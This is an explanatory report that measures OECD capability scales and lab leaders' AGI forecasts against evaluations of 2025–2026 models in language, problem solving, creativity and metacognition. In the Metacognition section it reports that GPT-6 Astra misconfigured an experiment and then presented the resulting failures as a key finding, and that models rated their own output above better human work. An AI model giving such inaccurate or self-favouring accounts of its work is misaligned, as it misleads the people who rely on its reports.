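Some of the OECD's scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and this choice can completely change how capable a system appears. If 1% of the world's people have trained in a profession and nobody else can do its tasks, a system that matches the profession's median member outperforms 99.5% of humanity. That system would be competent by DeepMind's 2023 standard, which compares AI only with people who have the skill, but extraordinary compared with the whole population.

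Romero and colleagues use the whole world's population as their reference. They define the difficulty of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where L is the level, p is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly, and B is the factor by which that share shrinks at each level. With B = 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1. If 1% can answer it, it is at level 2, because 0.01 is 10 to the power of −2, and if one person in a thousand can answer it, it is at level 3. A task that only the better half of the imaginary profession can do has p = 0.005 and a level of about 2.3.

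No one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore had LLMs estimate how the whole world would do on existing tests, including the OECD's own PISA. The LLMs received each question, the test-takers' results and a description of the test-takers. To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave LLMs the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test.

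The predictions were off by an average of only 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of public reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. On TIMSS, the predicted results had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the actual results, while the subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83 with the overall results, so the LLMs' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse. Estimates for the whole world require much more extrapolation, and there are no true figures to check them against, so for now the approach is more useful for defining human level than for measuring it precisely.

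### Why 3 out of 5 is not 60%

The OECD's levels are not equally spaced, so level 3 does not mean 60% of human ability. Even if they were, level 3 would be 50% of the way up, because the scales run from 1 to 5.

Treating level 3 as 60% of level 5 could be misleading. With B = 10 in the formula, one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question, so a hundred times as many people can answer the level 3 question.

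The steps between levels may also differ from one ability to another. When Romero and colleagues tested 18 existing difficulty scales designed with B = 10 in mind, they estimated a base of about 32 for the volume of material in a task, 6.7 for metacognition and roughly 1 for comprehension. At face value, about one person in 300 would succeed at level 3 in metacognition, compared with one in 33,000 for volume. For comprehension, questions at higher levels were hardly more difficult. These are not the OECD's scales, though Hernández-Orallo worked on both projects. But the estimates show that levels experts wrote to be evenly spaced can be very uneven when compared with human results.

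Any calculation that uses the OECD's levels as numbers, such as the AI Capability Gap index in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, depends on an assumption about how far apart the levels are. A gap of one level may mean much more on one scale than on another.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI against a well-educated adult on ten cognitive domains, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. This does not mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of what such an adult does. One of GPT-5's largest deficits was in storing long-term memories, and a worker who could not do that would struggle in most jobs.

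### Commercial and institutional motives

AI companies have an interest in predicting that human-level AI will arrive soon. If it is two years away, investors have a reason to fund enormous data centres now, and governments have a reason to listen to the people building it. Aguilera Briones points out that Altman has questioned whether AGI is a useful term while OpenAI has continued to raise money on the promise of building it. Whoever defines AGI can also influence company valuations and the timing of regulation.

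There is some evidence that interests affected the wording. Anthropic was more definite about dates in its submission to the White House than Amodei had been in his essay five months earlier, though the company had not announced any discovery that would justify the added certainty.

Commercial motives are a much weaker explanation for the dates the lab leaders gave. Hassabis's dates in 2025 were mostly later than Altman's and Amodei's, but they should have been much the same if a leader's commercial position decided his forecast. Altman also said things that were bad for hype, such as that GPT-5 wasn't AGI.

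Hassabis is an imperfect test of whether motives explain the forecasts. Google can pay for his research out of its other businesses, so he has less need to impress outside investors, and he benefits if people take his competitors' claims less seriously. But if early dates can be attributed to a wish to raise money and late dates to a wish to embarrass rivals, the argument from motives fits any forecast and explains very little. His dates also differ partly because he requires human-level AI to have every human cognitive capability.

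The OECD has interests of its own. It calls its framework "principled and cautious", describes itself as "uniquely positioned" to assess AI, and hopes that governments and companies will adopt the indicators as a global reference point. It also plans to develop new tests for the levels that lack them. It therefore has good reason to avoid overstating what AI can do and to argue that companies' claims need independent checking.

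Institutional caution may explain the emphasis on reliability, but it didn't lower every rating. The experts gave LLMs the higher of two possible levels in language, though they may have chosen the lower one in metacognition. They also rated the best system of any kind, which raised the scores for creativity and problem solving above what LLMs would have earned.

Aguilera Briones cites surveys of experts who do not run AI companies. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. This median is far later than the lab leaders' dates, as one would expect if commercial interests made the leaders optimistic. But the surveys also used a tougher definition than most of the leaders did. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the experts' median was 2116. Changing the question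 moved their median by 69 years, far more than the gaps between Altman's, Amodei's and Hassabis's dates.

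## How do the models of 2025 and 2026 compare with both?

By December 2026 the best models had surpassed some of the OECD experts' descriptions of LLMs, most clearly in mathematics. They still fell short of professional standards in much ordinary office work, and none fitted Amodei's description of powerful AI. The OECD has not rated these models, so comparing them with its level descriptions only illustrates where a new rating might fall. The OECD also requires consistent performance, so a single success wouldn't be enough.

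### Language

Hallucination, one of the weaknesses that the OECD's experts found in LLMs' use of language, seems to matter less than it did. Mollick (2026), who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November, concludes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and measuring a hallucination rate would require a large set of questions with known answers.

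Learning has improved less. The research group Epoch AI built EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, to see whether AI gets better at a hard task by attempting it. *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) reports that the results suggest AI struggles to learn from experience.

That result counts against level 5, which requires lifelong learning, more than against level 4. The OECD's level 4 requires only that "continuous learning" let developers release major new versions without significant changes to a model's architecture. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 within a couple of months, which might be enough, but outsiders can't tell how much of the architecture changed. Level 4 also requires ability in some languages with little written material, and a model's general scores are weak evidence of that. LLMs now seem to be securely at level 3, where the OECD had them on the lower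 threshold, but it's unclear whether they reach level 4.

### Problem solving

The experts rated LLMs near level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. Level 3 requires the ability to turn word problems into structured models and to reason about social and ethical questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that reasoning models were already improving at both.

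The study tested 15 LLMs on questions from a set of 16,108 covering 63 tasks. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as length that make a question harder. An LLM rated each question's demands on each scale from 0 to 5 or more. Plotting a model's success rate against these demands shows roughly where the model begins to fail. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question rated 4 on that scale, whatever the model's other strengths.

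Larger models mainly had more knowledge. Reasoning models such as o1 improved in quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, in understanding people's minds. But the researchers still called current systems "highly unreliable and unpredictable", which was also the OECD's reason for discounting o1. Three of the researchers, Kyllonen, Hernández-Orallo and Chen, also helped write the OECD's scales for problem solving and metacognition.

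Levels 4 and 5 concern unstructured problems, including those of professional work. In October 2026 Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

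Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, the average for Anthropic's best model rose 17 points in about a month, while the average for OpenAI's did not rise.

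"None on any task" slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch has removed at least one task that AI learned to do. Epoch dropped basic chart-making once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. The score therefore doesn't measure what share of Epoch's work AI can do.

Other tests of paid work give very different pass rates. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 led on a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks but fully solved only 3% of them. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026), researchers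 graded work from 1 to 9 and counted 7 as usable without edits. Models of late 2025 reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9 was never above 50%.

| Test | Work | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, November 2026 | Tasks from Epoch's own work | All that Epoch expects of an employee | No task; 82% average score |
| The Decoder's 91 tasks | Knowledge work | Fully solved | 3% of tasks |
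| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects such as 3D design, video and data analysis | At least as good as a paid professional | 15.8% of projects |
| MIT | Many types of work | Usable without edits | About 65% of tasks |

The MIT researchers tested the oldest models in the table and found the highest pass rate. The tasks differ, but the pass mark clearly has a large effect on the results. Requiring perfection can also make models look less able than they are. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that must all be right, which is much harder than a single addition but requires no more mathematical ability. Long office tasks are partly like this, which helps explain how a model can average 82% without completing any task.

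Someone who needs the work done, though, needs the whole task to be right. LLMs probably now meet the mathematical part of level 3 and can do some of the professional work in level 4. Level 4 also requires AI to learn from past experience, and LLMs did poorly at this on EBR-bench. LLMs are much further from level 5, which involves finding and solving problems that cross several fields. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

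### Creativity

For the OECD, Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote that LLMs "seem unable to produce outputs that transform (i.e. advance) human thought", because they rely on text that people have already written. Their claim is no longer tenable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

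Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). He therefore supplied some of the judgement about what to try, and it's hard to say how far Claude would have got alone. But mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so guidance from one of them can't account for the result.

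The proof does not put Claude at level 5, because the OECD also requires a level 5 system to decide for itself what to create and why. It also does not show that Claude is reliably creative. An unreliable model can succeed more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can reject a hundred bad proofs and keep the one that works. No program can do this for wedding speeches, one of the OECD's examples of level 4.

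Level 4 requires AI to refine its work and suit it to the context, and the models Epoch tested did this poorly. In the November research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. In October, Epoch showed Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's human designer made a clean, simple one. Mollick, however, judged a video made by Fable 5.2 to be at the level of a human expert. He had asked the model for something that would show off its abilities and gave it no further help. This was a single piece of work with a very open brief, so the model had few requirements to meet.

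LLMs now seem to have passed the level 2 that the OECD gave them in 2024. They have produced work of historic importance, which belongs near the top of the scale, but they still do badly at some of what level 4 requires. The OECD's scale is based on the assumption that a system will master the lower levels first, so no single level describes LLMs well.

### Metacognition

Epoch's tests include several examples of poor self-monitoring. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget (the amount of text they had to work with) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first. In the November tests, models also preferred their own output to better human work.

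The Decoder describes a related change in the mistakes models make. Weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. The stronger models' mistakes are harder for a customer to notice, and apparently harder for the model itself to detect.

At level 3 of the OECD's scale, a system must critically evaluate its own knowledge. The Epoch results suggest that the best models of 2026 don't do this dependably when they judge their own work, but the results don't measure calibration. A well-calibrated model might know when to say "I don't know" and still overrate its own report or miss a flaw in its experiment, because judging the quality of work is different from judging whether a fact is correct.

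The OECD's level 5 example, finding the "eclipse" file and emailing it, sounds much easier than these research tasks, and agents can now attempt it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can draft email and organise a calendar, and that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computers. It still missed more than a quarter of the marks, and an agent that emails the wrong file may not be able to recall it.

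The example covers only a small part of the level's description. The assistant has to judge whether it has access to the email system and when to give up. But the description also includes long-term tasks that overlap with others, and decisions about whether to delegate, improve one's own skills or abandon a task. An agent could always find the right file without facing most of these decisions. The research tasks at Epoch are a better test of the description, and the models did badly on them.

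### Profiles of single models

Unlike the OECD, other researchers have profiled single models. *A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, weighted its ten domains equally to score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 scored close to zero for storing long-term memories, which fits the EBR-bench results a year later.

An average hides such a weakness. If the ten scores were multiplied together instead, a zero in one domain would make the result zero. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' post cites a less drastic method that also penalises uneven profiles and puts GPT-5 at roughly 24%. The reader also notes that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which neither the 57% average nor the 24% score would have helped much to predict.

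In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's beliefs. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each ability matters for their work. The systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families. Models from different companies therefore seem to have similar strengths and weaknesses, which gives some support to the OECD's approach of rating LLMs as a group.

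Prunty and colleagues warn that their suitability scores don't show whether a system is good enough for a task. The employees said how important each ability was, but not how much of it the work required. A model can therefore get a high score and still fail, so Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try out first.

### Amodei's list and the forecasts

Amodei's powerful AI has six properties, and the evidence above bears on four of them.

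| Property | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but models fail at ordinary research tasks |
| Uses all computer interfaces better than the most capable people | Partly met | GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0; the best players still beat AI at a difficult computer game |
| Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks alone | Partly met | Fable 5 matched professionals on 15.8% of freelance projects |
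| Controls robots and laboratory equipment | No verdict | These studies did not test it |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met | Models write far faster than people, but Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Copies cooperate as people do | No verdict | These studies tested models singly |

The computer game is *Slay the Spire*, in which players build a deck of cards and use strategy to win. Models have to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Six months earlier, leading models had struggled to win at all. The game is nearly a decade old, so some of the models' success may come from text about it in their training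 data. But Astra also won 35% of its runs at the hardest setting of the sequel, released in 2026, where top players win about 95%.

Most of the lab leaders' dated forecasts have not come due.

| Forecast | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: the first agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Partly met | Models did usable work on many of MIT's tasks, but the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects |
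| Altman: systems capable of novel insights, probably in 2026 | Met | The Riemann proof |
| Altman: robots that do real-world tasks, perhaps in 2027 | Not yet due | |
| Altman: superintelligence in a few thousand days, perhaps longer | Not yet due | The period runs from about 2030 |
| Amodei: powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | Not yet due | 2026 was the earliest date, and no model has all six properties |
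| Anthropic: powerful AI expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due, unmet so far | A few months remain |
| Amodei: AI better than almost all people at almost everything, in 2027 or somewhat later | Not yet due | |
| Amodei: AI more capable than everyone, perhaps in one to two years from January 2026 | Not yet due | The period starts in January 2027 |
| Hassabis: AGI in three to five years, later five to ten | Not yet due | The earliest date is 2028 |

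Amodei said powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but allowed for a much longer wait, so he will not be wrong if the year ends without it. If it has not arrived by 2030, that would count against him, because he thought it almost certain by then. Anthropic's forecast on its website is much easier to check and looks unlikely to come true, because AI would have to go within months from failing every task in Epoch's November test to matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

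Whether GPT-6 is close to AGI, as OpenAI says, depends on the definition of AGI. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. OpenAI has long defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but GPT-6 Astra met only 65% of Epoch's criteria on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly.

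Hassabis set a different kind of test when he asked whether AI could come up with general relativity or invent a game as good as Go. Claude's proof is a greater achievement than most scientists will ever manage, but it answers a question that a mathematician posed in 1859, and Hassabis wants AI to find the question as well.
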